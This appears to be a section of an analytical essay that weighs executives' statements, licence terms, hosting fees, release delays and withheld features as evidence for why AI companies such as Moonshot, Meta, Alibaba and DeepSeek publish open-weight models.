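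Sutskever's message alone would have suggested that OpenAI wanted to damage Stability, while Murati's alone would have suggested a more ordinary commercial motive. Executives can support the same release for different reasons, so a quotation from one of them should count only as that person's motive until there is evidence that it was the reason the company approved the release.

No such release followed soon after the email. In early 2025, when asked on Reddit about publishing weights, Altman said OpenAI was "discussing" it. He thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but not everyone there agreed, and publishing weights was not the highest priority, according to the remarks Willison reproduced. OpenAI published open-weight language models in August 2025, almost three years after the email. By then the original purpose was obsolete, because Meta had launched its open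 Llama models in February 2023 and many other developers had followed.

It is unclear why OpenAI dropped the original plan. ChatGPT came out the month after the email and was an immediate success, which may have given the staff more urgent work. Whatever the cause, discouraging newcomers was not enough reason for OpenAI to release the model when Altman wanted. Anyone who read the email in October 2022 and took it as proof of what OpenAI would do next would have been wrong.

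Altman was also using the email to win directors' support for something he already wanted to do, and an executive in that position will choose the reasons most likely to persuade them. Directors who worried about giving technology away might have been reassured to read that doing so would protect OpenAI's lead. The email is therefore good evidence of what Altman thought would persuade his board, and somewhat weaker evidence of what he cared about. Private messages still belong at the top of the ranking, but a message written to win approval deserves less trust than one that only reports a decision.

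### Openness as a way to hire researchers

An older message from Sutskever better reflects a laggard's situation, because he wrote it in January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old and far behind Google. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email chain in which Musk forwarded a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

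Here the chief scientist of a company that was behind its rivals said in private that it was being open to help with hiring, and that he expected the openness to end. The main limitation is that he was writing about research in general, years before anyone was arguing over whether to release the weights of large language models. Publishing papers lets researchers build a reputation without giving competitors a finished product, so recruiting may justify open research more easily than open weights.

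Musk gave the same reason when he and Altman were drafting OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015. The draft committed OpenAI to benefiting humanity, free from any duty to make money, and Musk emailed Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A month earlier, also in private, he had told Altman he would make time for the project because AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence and "action should follow belief". He seems to have held the belief and also known that it would attract researchers, so a public statement can be sincere even when it is meant to recruit.

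Each side in a lawsuit publicises the messages that help its case. OpenAI released Sutskever's email in March 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. Fortune's quotation of the key sentence stopped just before the part about recruitment, which mattered little to that dispute but matters most here. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer confronted Musk with his "yup" and asked whether Musk's company, xAI, had opened its advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. The lawyers were arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so messages about why it might publish a model helped them only by chance, and others on that subject may never have come out.

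An open release meant to deny a leader its profits may weaken the leader less than a laggard hopes, because the leader can learn from it too. One exhibit shows Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warning Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. He wrote that continuing to do research in the open might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. The same can happen with open weights, especially when the developer also publishes its methods.

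### What companies tell investors

Meta's executives discuss their reasons on earnings calls with financial analysts. On the call of 1 February 2024, Zuckerberg said that publishing Llama helped Meta to recruit, and that outside developers would improve the models and make them cheaper to run. If Llama became an industry standard, he said, Meta could more easily use what others built. He added that Meta lost little by sharing the underlying model because its advantage lay in its data and products.

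In the terms of the earlier sum, Zuckerberg claimed gains from the ecosystem and from talent, and few forgone sales. Those reasons would still apply if somebody repaid OpenAI for every customer it lost. They are probably real, since shareholders could sue over a false account. It is harder to infer anything from his not mentioning rent denial, because few chief executives would tell shareholders that they were spending billions to make a competitor poorer, particularly when competition authorities might be listening.

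Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gives the kind of explanation that investors like. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him as saying that Alibaba benefits because open source "will drive demand for AI", including training and running models. Alibaba rents out the servers for both. At the World Government Summit in 2026, he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google that also own the cloud and the applications. The comparison favors Alibaba, but outsiders can check part of it against the growth of its cloud business.

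Even if Tsai is right about the demand, it doesn't fully explain why Alibaba publishes its own models, because customers could rent Alibaba's servers to run DeepSeek's free models instead. Tsai also said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holiday travel and slept on the office floor until it had shipped a competitive model. Cloud demand alone would hardly have required such a hurry. Alibaba may have feared losing developers to DeepSeek or losing its standing as a leading Chinese laboratory, and in either case it was responding to a Chinese competitor.

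Companies are also legally liable for what they say in a share prospectus, which they publish before selling shares to the public. In the prospectuses of listed developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax, the breakdown of revenue and the list of risks are more useful here than the general remarks about strategy. Income from clients who pay for help with a free model would be evidence that the motive was ecosystem capture. A warning that clients might run the free model without paying would give some idea of the sales the company expected to lose. A company can also name the competitors it fears most in its list of risks, and those are the ones whose losses it might value.

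### Yang Zhilin before and after Kimi K2

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, made the most direct remark about laggards. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, an interviewer asked him about open source. In Kotasthane and colleagues' translation, he said that closed developers attract more talent and capital and would end up with better models. If he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He said laggards might do it "to stir things up", or might publish a small model because it "has no value anyway" if kept closed.

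People who suspect rent denial can point to "stir things up", although the phrase could also mean attracting attention. The remark about value fits a different explanation, that a company that is behind has almost no sales to lose. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, gives a similar account of Chinese companies, which he says "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". He says they benefit by learning from one another's releases, like students in a study group, which doesn't require the American leaders to lose anything.

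Yang's remark only roughly fits the third row of the table. He had no open release to defend, but he had a closed model to sell and investors paying for it, so he stood to gain from describing open source as a tactic for companies that were losing. He knew that the audience matters, since in an interview published the month before, he was asked what story a model developer should tell and replied that it "depends on investors' mindsets" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*). The remark became awkward for him sixteen months after he made it, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 openly and so used the tactic he had attributed to losing companies.

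In August 2025 another interviewer asked Yang whether the release came from belief or was a market manoeuvre. He said it was both. Publishing the weights did not help Moonshot improve its base model, he said, but it did help the company find customers. His example was a start-up that trains its own legal assistant on top of K2. This is ecosystem capture without one of its usual benefits. Jamison and Yu's estimate of the long-run value of openness depends partly on developers learning from outside users, but Yang did not expect such learning to improve his base model.

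The example also conflicts with the February 2024 interview, in which Yang predicted that fine-tuning might eventually disappear because users would be able to tell a good enough model what they wanted in ordinary instructions. By August 2025, his commercial case for open weights depended on a customer doing further training. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only the near term. But each statement suited his business when he made it, and a reader who had seen only one of them would not have known that.

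I would be a mistake to treat the 2024 answer as the confession and the 2025 answer as the cover story.

Yang's earlier statement was a general prediction about what laggards would do, made more than a year before Moonshot decided anything. It shows he knew that a company might release a model openly to cut its rivals' profits, and his later answer of "both" leaves room for that motive. Neither answer shows that Moonshot would have kept K2 closed if the release had cost OpenAI and Anthropic nothing.

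### Reasons of principle

In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing "earns us respect". He said DeepSeek set out to reach the technical frontier and help the whole ecosystem develop, not to make a quick profit. In his view, Chinese companies had for years left innovation to others and concentrated on making money from it, and he wanted to change that.

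DeepSeek was already publishing models by then, so Liang had releases to defend, and his words would also have appealed to the researchers he wanted to hire. But he admitted to wanting respect, which benefits DeepSeek, so his account is not purely idealistic. He also said that the protection a company gets from keeping its technology closed is temporary, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. If he believed that, he would have expected to lose few sales by publishing. The reasons in his answer, which are belief in openness, reputation and few lost sales, could together justify a release without any wish to harm OpenAI.

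In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that publishing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue as it would hurt a closed developer's, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also recalled how Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for iPhones, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. This is one of the few public explanations in which a rival's power is part of the problem. However, Zuckerberg wanted a secure supply of good models for Meta, and an open ecosystem could give him that even if OpenAI's profits did not fall.

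A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted with his earlier commitment. In Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". His main argument was now about power. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, and that people are safer when many of them have capable AI and can check one another.

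This argument is hard to separate from rivalry. Zuckerberg wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that if they lead, large institutions will gain power over individuals. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to want OpenAI and Anthropic to fall behind. If the imagined insurer covered those companies' losses, individuals would still have Meta's free models, so his aim of wide access would be unaffected. But the insured companies could keep spending on research, which would hinder the part of his aim that concerns who leads.

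Zuckerberg also used the essay to ask the government for fewer restrictions on training data and to defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Both would help Meta compete. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign that included a Wall Street Journal opinion piece and the release of a small model family, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. She suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it hoped to use openness as a political argument for support.

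Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, although Chinese ones compete directly with Meta's. That makes his belief in openness somewhat more credible, but such restrictions could also have led to limits on open models in general, including Meta's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but objected that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

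Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI. He was arguing against rules that would delay American releases, but the point applies equally to giving away a leading model, and it may help explain why he promised to publish only "some" models. That word is more useful to an observer than the pages about principle, because Meta's later releases will show which models he meant.

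### Ask what would have changed the decision

Even an honest speaker may name a motive that made no difference, because the company had enough other reasons to release the model anyway. If a founder gloated about OpenAI's losses in a private message, that would show that the founder welcomed them, but not that the company would have held the model back without that motive.

People also rank their own motives in a flattering order. Heath quotes an entry from Brockman's diary, written while OpenAI was considering a for-profit structure: "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Brockman later said under oath that his primary consideration was whether OpenAI could achieve its mission, and that money was secondary but "definitely mattered". He wasn't trying to persuade anyone in his diary, so the entry is strong evidence that he thought about the money. But neither the entry nor the answer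 he gave years later, as a defendant, can settle whether he would have chosen differently without the money.

Statements are therefore most useful when the speaker says what would make them stop being open. Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, and it did. Yang said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, but when Moonshot later published Kimi K2, it was still behind the leaders, so he has not yet had to decide whether to publish a leading model. Liang gave no such condition in the passages quoted here. To learn about a founder's motives, an interviewer would do better to ask what would make the company keep its next model closed than why it published the last one.

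## Examine the licence, the timing and what is held back

What a company publishes, when, and under which licence can be better evidence of its motive than anything its founder tells an interviewer. A founder can claim almost any motive with little consequence, but a company gives up money it could have asked for if it lets every cloud company host its model free of charge, and it loses developers to other models if it asks for too much.

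### What each motive predicts

Each of the six motives would lead a company to design its release differently.

| Motive | Licence | Timing | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent denial | Anyone may host the model, free of charge | Weights at launch, while the model is most competitive | Its strongest model, ready to use; methods can stay private |
| Ecosystem capture | Free for most developers, with attribution terms and limits on resale | Perhaps a short head start for the company's own service | Good weights and tools, with some features kept for paying customers |
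| Recruiting | Makes little difference | A paper at or near launch | A detailed paper with named authors |
| Research reputation | Outsiders may test the model and build on it | Weights soon after the company announces its scores | A detailed paper with named authors, and enough for outsiders to check it |
| Belief in openness | A standard licence without commercial limits | As soon as the company thinks release is safe | Training data and code as well as weights |
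| Regulatory positioning | Terms that meet the legal definition of an open model | Close to a political decision | Whatever lawmakers reward |

The row for rent denial follows from the price ceiling, because an open model limits a leader's price only if it can do the leader's work cheaply. A company that cared only about rent denial would publish its best model and let as many hosts as possible compete to sell it. It would have no reason to explain its training methods, which the leaders could copy.

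Many of the predictions overlap. The permissive MIT licence, for example, suits a company that wants to hurt OpenAI, one that wants as many developers as possible, and one that believes in openness. A licence term is more informative when it would work against one of these motives. The best example is a fee for hosts, which several developers have started to ask for.

### Who needs permission to host

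When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost anyone could use it commercially. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time had to ask Meta for a licence. That limit applied to the largest consumer platforms, several of which compete with Meta for users and advertising, but OpenAI was far below it. Another term barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models, but the output of a weaker model would have been of little use to OpenAI.

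Meta also had agreements that gave it a percentage of what hosting companies earn from Llama, according to a filing, unredacted in March 2025, in a copyright lawsuit by a group of authors. In 2023, Zuckerberg told analysts that he wanted such deals with the big cloud companies but didn't expect much revenue from them soon. Even a small share adds to the hosts' costs, and a company that only wanted Llama to be as cheap as possible would not have asked for it.

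Moonshot began with a milder condition. In July 2025 it added one paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This is free advertising, which we would expect if the motive were either ecosystem capture or reputation. The requirement doesn't count against rent denial, because showing a name adds almost nothing to a host's costs.

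The licence for Kimi K3, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps the attribution term and adds a hosting clause. A company that sells others access to the model must first reach an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. All of their revenue counts towards the limit, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

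Companies that use K3 internally are exempt, however large they are. So are companies that build it into a specific feature of their own product or only pass requests on to another host. A bank with revenue of $50 billion can run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot, but a cloud company with revenue of $25 million has to negotiate before selling access.

Moonshot's licence doesn't include a price. In August 2026, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that the company wanted up to 30% of what the three American cloud companies would earn from K3. Reuters' sources said that the talks were early and might not lead to a deal, but that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the platform usually takes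 a cut of the developer's sales instead.

Moonshot has reason to care about other companies' sales of Kimi services, because its share could be large for a company of its size. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* works through a hypothetical example in which other companies sell $1 billion of Kimi services a year and Moonshot receives an average of 20%, or $200 million. When Moonshot raised money in May, its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at just over $200 million, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

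Other Chinese developers have chosen different terms. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that MiniMax barred all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Alibaba set different terms for its small and large Qwen 3.8 models. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), anyone may sell the small model, but large businesses need a separate licence to sell access to the large one or to build an "AI work assistant" on it. Wallstreetcn says such assistants include coding tools and office software.

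| Model | Who needs further permission |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at release |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Nobody, but very large products must display the name |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | Every commercial user |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Hosts with revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (2026) | Hosts and makers of work assistants with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
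| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion in 12 months, which must pass a safety review |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8-27B, Tencent Hy4 preview, StepFun Step 3.7 Flash (2026) | Nobody |

Dropping a permissive licence can suggest that a developer plans to charge for its model, so it helps to check the new terms. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 without the MIT licence it had used for some earlier models, but the new terms restrict only hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue, which must pass a safety review. Wallstreetcn reads this as an attempt to control how the model is used, since the licence doesn't require hosts to share revenue. Zhipu could still use the review to put pressure on a large host, but nothing in the licence indicates that it plans to.

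MiniMax's ban is the hardest of these terms to reconcile with rent denial. Researchers can study M2.7, and MiniMax can still build its reputation with it, but no cloud company may sell it without permission. Unless MiniMax grants permission readily, the model will take few paying customers from anyone. MiniMax may have since relaxed the ban. By August, Wallstreetcn described its terms as requiring written permission only above a certain level of revenue.

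### Why a hosting fee counts against pure rent denial

Imagine again that an insurer repays OpenAI and Anthropic for every dollar they lose to Kimi K3. Moonshot would still collect its share from the hosts, so it benefits from the fee whether or not its rivals are harmed. The fee also slightly reduces the harm, because hosts have to charge more to cover it. A company that published only to deny rivals their profits would have no reason to include the fee in its licence.

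A fee also changes which motives are decisive. In the earlier example, the company gained 145 from publishing and gave up 120 in sales. The surplus of 25 was smaller than the 40 it gained from rivals' losses, so that gain was decisive. Suppose the company now collects 30 in hosting fees, and the higher hosting price reduces the gain from rivals' losses from 40 to 36. The total gain rises to 171 and the surplus to 51. The company would publish even without the 36, so rent denial is no longer decisive.

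The result could be different for a company with more to lose. If it had to give up 160 in sales, it would not publish for 145 but would publish for 171. The surplus would be only 11, so without either the fees or the 36 from rivals' losses, it would not publish. Evidence of a hosting fee therefore rules out a company that cares only about its rivals' losses. In other cases, it makes rent denial less likely to be decisive, but an observer would need some idea of the forgone sales to conclude more.

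Defenders of the rent-denial theory can reply that a licensed model may still be much cheaper than the leaders' models, and the earlier example supports them. In that example, the open model cost $5 to run and competition pushed its price down to $5, which capped the leader's price at $15 and its rent at $5. If hosts must hand over 30% of their revenue, they need to charge about $7.14 to keep $5. The cap on the leader's price then rises to about $17.14 and its rent to about $7.14. Without any open model, the rent would be $30, so a model with a 30% fee reduces the leader's rent by more than nine-tenths as much as a free one would.

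Actual prices fit this reply, though less neatly. According to Fortune's figures, K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, 70% less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. RedMonk estimates that using K3 costs about half as much as using Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as using Fable. A customer whose work K3 can do has good reason to switch, even if the host pays Moonshot a generous share.

But K3's price has not fallen as one would expect for a model that many companies can host. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter, most charging exactly what Moonshot charged. In August, Wallstreetcn found that prices were still close together, even though the hosts differ in size and in what they pay for chips. Only a few, such as DigitalOcean, were slightly cheaper. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. The hosts may have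 had too few machines to need to compete, or may have copied the best-known price. But Moonshot was working closely with many of them, and the hosting clause gives it a say over who can sell the model.

If a host paid 30% of a $15 price, Moonshot would receive $4.50 per million output tokens. That share alone is more than the full price Fortune lists for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ($4.40) and about five times the price it lists for DeepSeek V4 ($0.87). These models differ in size and quality, so the comparison doesn't show how much profit Moonshot makes. But it suggests that Moonshot could have put more pressure on the leaders' prices and chose to earn more instead.

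Moonshot may not be able to insist on its terms for long. Wallstreetcn expects Moonshot's bargaining position to weaken once another open model offers similar performance under a looser licence. RedMonk adds that standard licences depend on copyright, and courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. If it does not, a host might ignore the clause and accept the legal risk. Hosts still have another reason to sign, because they want Moonshot's technical help and early access to its next model.

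The hosting clause also fits poorly with regulatory positioning. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the American government might struggle in court to stop companies from downloading and using open weights, because a download could count as exempt "information". A contract with Moonshot is much easier to prohibit. American officials were already discussing restrictions on Chinese models when Moonshot published the licence, so the company accepted more legal risk in return for revenue. If its main aim had been to avoid regulation, it would have kept the K2 licence.

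Chinese developers had an obvious reason to look for such revenue. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) notes that they earned almost nothing when other companies hosted their models, and reports Goldman Sachs's view that they could charge cloud platforms for "paid weights". That is a commercial explanation for the stricter licences, but it doesn't explain why the developers accepted such a bad bargain before. They may have wanted users first and revenue later, as ecosystem capture would predict. Or they may have cared about something other than revenue, including causing losses for the market leaders, until the training bills grew too large.

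### What Alibaba and Meta kept back

The features a company leaves out of an open release can be as informative as the licence. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the open version of Qwen 3.8-Max accepts only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The paid version on Alibaba's cloud can also read images, answer without the extra reasoning and use built-in tools. It handles a million tokens at once by default, about four times the open version's default.

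Alibaba could have included at least some of this. Its much smaller Qwen 3.8-27B, which anyone may use and resell, reads images and lets users turn the reasoning off. The company apparently gave the small model a full set of features and reserved some of the large model's features for its cloud customers. This would be a strange choice for rent denial. A business that needs to process photographs or scanned documents can't replace a leader's model with the open version of Qwen 3.8-Max, so the leader can keep charging it a high price.

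The arrangement makes good sense for ecosystem capture. eWeek describes the small model as a way to attract developers, who then pay Alibaba when their projects grow and need the large one. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) similarly calls the release "platform capture". Both infer the plan from the terms. eWeek also overstates how well the plan would work by calling the $50 million trigger inevitable for growing projects. The terms mainly affect companies that sell access to the model or compete with Alibaba's own work tools, so a manufacturer that uses Qwen 3.8-Max to sort its own invoices can grow to any size without needing a separate licence.

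Meta has held back more. Its August release, Muse Glimmer, is a small model that Meta trained on the output of the larger Muse Spark. Meta promised to publish Spark's weights too, but RedMonk found that it had not yet done so. A small model can run on a laptop and win over many developers, but it does little to limit what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for difficult work. The case for rent denial will be stronger if Meta later publishes a model close to the frontier.

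A company may publish a small model simply because few people can run a large one. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Almost everyone who uses it has to pay a host to run it, so a company that wants hobbyists and small firms to experiment would do better to publish something smaller. Publishing a small model is therefore weak evidence against rent denial, while removing features from a large one is somewhat stronger evidence.

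### How long the weights take to arrive

Many developers now sell a new model through their own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish K3's weights. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba began selling Qwen 3.8-Max on 2 August 2026. It had published the weights by 13 August, when Forkast analysed the licence. RedMonk says 10 to 14 days is typical for Chinese developers. American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, if they published the weights at all.

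Moonshot can't have earned much from its 11 days of exclusive sales before it released the weights. At the annual rate of $200 million its adviser gave in May, it would have taken in about $6 million. Demand was higher after the launch, but Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to meet it. Even three times the old revenue would have recovered less than a tenth of the roughly $200 million it costs to train such a model.

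Meta's delay looks much longer but is harder to interpret. RedMonk records that Meta went from publishing weights on the day of the announcement to taking 96 days for Llama 3.1. That matches the time between April 2024, when Meta previewed its largest Llama 3 model, and July, when it released the finished version. In April, Meta was still training the model and was not selling it to anyone. Meta also announced Llama 4 Behemoth before it had finished training it, and never released the weights. RedMonk thinks that developers once delayed mainly for safety reviews and now more often delay for commercial reasons, but the Llama 3.1 delay isn't an example of either.

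An observer should rule out several ordinary explanations before treating a delay as a sign of motive:

- The developer may have announced the model before finishing it, as Meta did.
- It can correct a model on its own servers at any time but can't recall published weights, so it may test them for longer.
- Hosting companies need time to prepare. DigitalOcean had to choose hardware for K3, adapt its software and check the results against Moonshot's.
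- A new licence may require contracts with hosts before the weights are of much use to them.
- A government may want to review the model, or the developer may be waiting to learn whether it does.
- Early customers may have found faults that the developer wants to fix first.

Some reasons for a delay leave evidence. If hosts can offer a model on the day its weights appear, as Modal did with K3, they must have been working with the developer during the delay. If a developer names a date and keeps to it, it probably needed the time for a specific task. Moonshot also promised a date for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. When that model went on sale, Willison (2026) noted that the company had committed to publishing the weights by 4 November, and by 3 December Raschka was ranking it as the best open model.

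An observer can easily read too much into a pause in releases. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed models whose weights MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi had not released by early April 2026. It offered three explanations: pressure from regulators, a shared realisation that giving away the best models no longer paid, and a coordinated decision. The only evidence it cited for any of them was the timing and the similar wording of the companies' statements.

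Two of the missing models were out within three weeks. *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days* (Peremptory) reports that Zhipu published GLM-5.1 and MiniMax published M2.7 between 7 and 24 April, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also released new open models in that period. Own Your Mind (2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4's weights on the same day as the model, while Alibaba kept its most capable Qwen 3.6 model closed. Both sources are minor blogs, but they agree on the main facts.

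So the pause meant different things at different companies, and the licences were more informative than the length of the delay. At Zhipu it was an ordinary delay. At Alibaba it reflected a decision to keep the best model closed, which the company reversed with Qwen 3.8-Max in August. MiniMax did publish M2.7, but under the licence that bars commercial use, so the suspicion that it was having second thoughts was partly right.

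Even a confirmed delay is weak evidence about rent denial unless it is long. A leader gains little from another 11 days of safe profits but far more from a hundred, because models age quickly. Another hundred days would have roughly doubled the gap that Raschka measured in December. A company that regularly waited that long would give the leaders time to release something better, which a company intent on denying rents should avoid.

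### Would a paper alone attract researchers?

If papers alone are enough to attract good researchers, recruiting can't explain why a company also publishes its weights.

There is good evidence that scientists value the freedom to publish. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral research and looking for permanent jobs. Many had several offers, so Stern could compare what different employers offered the same person. Employers that allowed their scientists to publish offered roughly 25% less pay. The result held when he left out university jobs.

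Stern found the trade-off between pay and freedom only when he compared offers made to the same scientist. The best scientists tend to receive offers with both high pay and a lot of freedom, so the two seem to go together in a simple comparison across people. His sample was small, though, and employers that allow publishing may differ in other ways that scientists like, such as better colleagues or more interesting projects.

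If the same discount applied at an AI company with 100 researchers who would otherwise earn $1 million each, letting them publish would save it up to $25 million a year. That substantial saving could justify a generous policy on papers, but it is less clear that it could justify giving away a model that cost $200 million to train and might have brought in much more. Stern studied biologists in the 1990s, who were writing articles and not asking their employers to publish a main product.

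The best argument for releasing weights as well is that outsiders can check the claims. Alibaba's own results for Qwen 3.8-Max include five tests that it designed itself, and on some of the others it ran competing models in different software from its own model. Anyone who doubts the scores can download the model and run a fairer comparison. The developer of a closed model can also change what it serves after testing. A researcher whose model has done well in independent tests has a stronger claim to credit than one who has only the company's figures.

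But much of this checking works without the weights. Fortune compared K3 with Anthropic's Fable on the day K3 appeared, when nobody outside Moonshot could download it. Arena and Artificial Analysis, which rank models, can test a model through a paid service, as they routinely do with closed models. Downloaded weights matter more for studying how a model works internally or for training it further. By Alibaba's count, others have built more than 300,000 models from Qwen, which they could not have done from a paper alone.

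For an unknown company, the attention may matter more than the verification. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot before developers discovered that its open models were cheap and good at programming. The later models were also better than the first, so openness doesn't explain all of the interest, but Moonshot could hardly have attracted those developers by publishing papers alone.

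Recruiting and reputation should therefore matter more to an obscure company that publishes weights than to a famous one. A company with these motives is also likely to publish a paper that names its researchers. Meta's paper on Llama 2 listed 68 authors, and DeepSeek's on R1 named about 200 contributors. The citation given in the model card for Qwen 3.8-Max is instead a blog post by "Qwen Team". Alibaba may not have finished a longer report, or may prefer not to give competitors a list of people to hire. But a company that had published the model chiefly to please its researchers would probably have credited them by name.

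### Publishing the data and code

A developer that believes in openness can be expected to release the most. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, comes closest to this with its OLMo models. It publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, so other researchers can see how a model learned something and try to change it. Ai2 wouldn't need to publish any of this to compete with OpenAI on price, because a hospital or software firm that wants a cheap model needs only the finished weights.

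OLMo is also poorly suited to denying rivals their profits because it is small. The largest model in the OLMo 3 family, from late 2025, has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as K3. Ai2 doesn't depend on selling access to its models, which makes it easier to act on principle. OLMo shows what a release looks like when research is the purpose, but it isn't evidence that a company with investors would do the same if it shared Ai2's beliefs.

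Withheld data is weaker evidence in the other direction. Developers train models on text that is partly under copyright, and publishing it would make it easier for authors and publishers to sue. A founder who sincerely believes in openness could still take a lawyer's advice to keep the data private. Legal risk is a weaker excuse for withholding code, although some code may depend on a company's particular machines and be of little use elsewhere.

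DeepSeek falls between Ai2 and Moonshot, and its releases are the hardest to classify. It puts its strongest models under the MIT licence, asks nothing of hosts and charges very little itself. It released V4's weights on the first day. An updated V4 Pro went on sale in August without its weights, but Willison soon reported that they had been released. Either rent denial or a belief in openness would explain these choices, though a belief in openness would not explain why the training data is missing.

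DeepSeek's papers suggest that it wanted more than to take revenue from its rivals. The R1 paper explains the company's training method in enough detail for others, including OpenAI and Google, to imitate it. It also describes two approaches that failed, which saved competitors the trouble of trying them. If taking their revenue had been DeepSeek's only aim, it could have published the weights and kept the method to itself.

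## Compare companies whose circumstances differ

Comparing companies can show whether a motive matters at all, whereas a licence or a delay shows how one company handled one release. For example, an observer can check whether a company similar to Alibaba but without a cloud business also publishes its models, since nobody can see what Alibaba itself would have done without one. The observer can also follow one company through a change, such as the arrival of a new competitor.

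If companies without a certain motive publish as much as those with it, a company doesn't need that motive to publish. The motive isn't enough by itself if companies that have it keep their models closed. Neither result shows why a particular company published, because companies can do the same thing for different reasons. A comparison can also mislead if the companies differ in some other way that matters, as happened in a dispute about computing power.

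### Do companies publish because they lack chips?

Kyle Chan argued in Scientific American that open weights let a company short of chips use machines that other companies have bought. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Takshashila Institution in India, reject this as the main explanation. They accept that Chinese companies may find it harder to serve customers than to train models. Training needs a fixed stock of chips for weeks or months, but serving needs more chips with every new user, and a mass-market service can need ten to a hundred times as many as training. But they argue that if the shortage were the main reason to publish weights, companies with few chips would publish and companies with many would stay closed. They see the opposite in China. Alibaba has the country's largest cloud infrastructure and publishes the most, while smaller start-ups often tried to sell closed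 models first.

Alibaba is a problematic example because it owns so many machines in order to rent them out. It needs other companies' servers less than anyone, but it also has more to gain than anyone when developers adopt a free model and need somewhere to run it. The two explanations predict opposite behaviour from Alibaba, and the effect of its cloud business could easily outweigh the effect of its plentiful chips. Its behaviour is therefore very weak evidence about Moonshot, which is short of machines and has no cloud business.

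Kotasthane and colleagues' other example, Meta, is a better comparison. When Meta published Llama, it had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, faced no export controls and sold no cloud services. So a company can publish a model even if it has neither a chip shortage nor a cloud business. But this doesn't show whether Moonshot would have published if it had owned as many chips as Meta.

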